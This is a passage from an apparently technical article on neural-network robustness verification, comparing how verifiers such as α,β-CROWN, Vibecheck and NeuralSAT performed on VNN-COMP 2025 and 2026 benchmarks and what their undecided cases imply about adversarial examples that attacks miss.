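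The verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2024 missed most of the hidden examples when given 100 seconds per case, and three gave false proofs. Two of the three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed on the same networks because both used a software library that contained a mistaken assumption about pooling layers. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence if they share code.

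By 2026, the best verifiers could find most hidden examples of this kind. The evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run verifiers on hardware of equal cost. Every case in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had an adversarial example, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so a tool could have guessed the answer. The 2026 version mixed in robust cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for its 60 cases:

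| Tool | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so it knew how the examples were planted. The 39 examples that Vibecheck found are better evidence that a general method can find them.

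### What verifiers can settle on larger networks

The strongest tools in the 2026 competition are branch-and-bound verifiers of the Beta-CROWN kind, run on graphics cards. They can handle networks that Reluplex could not have handled. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 queries on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The queries ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved that none of them had an adversarial example, so these queries can't be used to measure what attacks miss.

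The most useful figures come from six convolutional networks with certified training. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, the share of images with an adversarial example is the accuracy minus the other two shares, which assumes that the verifier timed out only on correctly classified images.

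| Data and budget | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
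| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 9.5% | 4.0% |

Of all 60,000 cases, 5% remained undecided. The two networks trained for 2/255 are also far more accurate than any CIFAR-10 network in UG100. Near-complete results therefore no longer require a network that is wrong half the time, but they still require training that makes verification easier.

Even a small undecided share can leave a lot of uncertainty about missed adversarial examples. On the wide network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples for 10.8% of the images and left 14.3% undecided. If all the undecided images had adversarial examples, it would have missed 57% of the images that have one. At 8/255, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 6% for both networks. These limits apply to the combined misses of the verifier and any attack it ran first, so an attack alone may have missed more.

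The undecided images can also prevent a comparison between networks. At 2/255, the true accuracy within the budget is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so either could be more robust.

Four other benchmarks in the competition used fewer images and shorter time limits. The table gives the results of the tool that settled the most cases, except for the vision transformers.

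| Networks | Images | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers of 250 (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10) | 180 | 25 | 127 | 16% |
| Two residual networks (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 127 | 33 | 20% |
| Residual network (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 139 | 39 | 11% |
| Two small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 123 | 0 | 39% |

The larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks is almost identical to ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier. The undecided shares for the residual networks are higher than they would be for ordinary test images, because the proposers removed the images that a fast verifier could prove robust.

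The vision transformers were trained mainly with PGD, so they are closer to the networks that people defend in practice. They process an image in patches and contain non-linear operations other than ReLUs. The proposers removed the images that were easy to verify and every image for which PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found an adversarial example within 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the remaining 200 images robust, and no tool found an adversarial example for any of the 200. So for at least 123 of these images, PGD found no adversarial example within 1/255 because none existed. The other 77 could be robust or could have adversarial examples that PGD missed.

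One tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 robust. No known counterexample contradicts this, but no other tool confirmed more than 123, and the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. Zhou and colleagues recount a similar case from 2023, in which the verifier Marabou's reported score of 100% on a vision transformer benchmark turned out to be unsound.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how hard the known adversarial examples are to find. On the CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple proved no image robust, yet it found 33 adversarial examples, the same number as α,β-CROWN. On the networks with seven layers of 250, it found 126, and the best tools found 127. So most of the known examples on these networks can be found without a powerful verifier. On SoundnessBench, by contrast, SuperSimple found none.

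This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some images were kept in the CIFAR-100 benchmark because they were known to have adversarial examples, and those may have been the easier ones to attack. Many of the undecided images could also be attackable. If all 28 undecided images on the seven-layer networks were, SuperSimple would have missed 19% of the attackable images instead of 1%.

Binarized networks are again a special case. On 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers with roughly one to two million parameters, α,β-CROWN found 36 adversarial examples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found only one. A failed search on a binarized network is therefore very weak evidence that it is robust.

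### When only a bracket remains

Each of these results applies to one budget and doesn't give the minimal distance. To find that, a verifier has to check a series of budgets, and those just below the minimum are usually among the hardest because even a slightly loose bound fails to rule out an adversarial example. If the verifier times out, the minimum is known only to lie between the largest distance proved safe and the attack distance. In 2019, Salman and colleagues reported attack distances 1.5 to 5 times the proven lower bound, so the attacks could have overestimated the minimum by up to 50% at the low end of that range and 400% at the high end.

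A narrow enough bracket can still be informative. If a verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within about 96% of the attack distance, it has shown that the attack overestimates the minimal distortion by at most 4%, without having to find the minimum.
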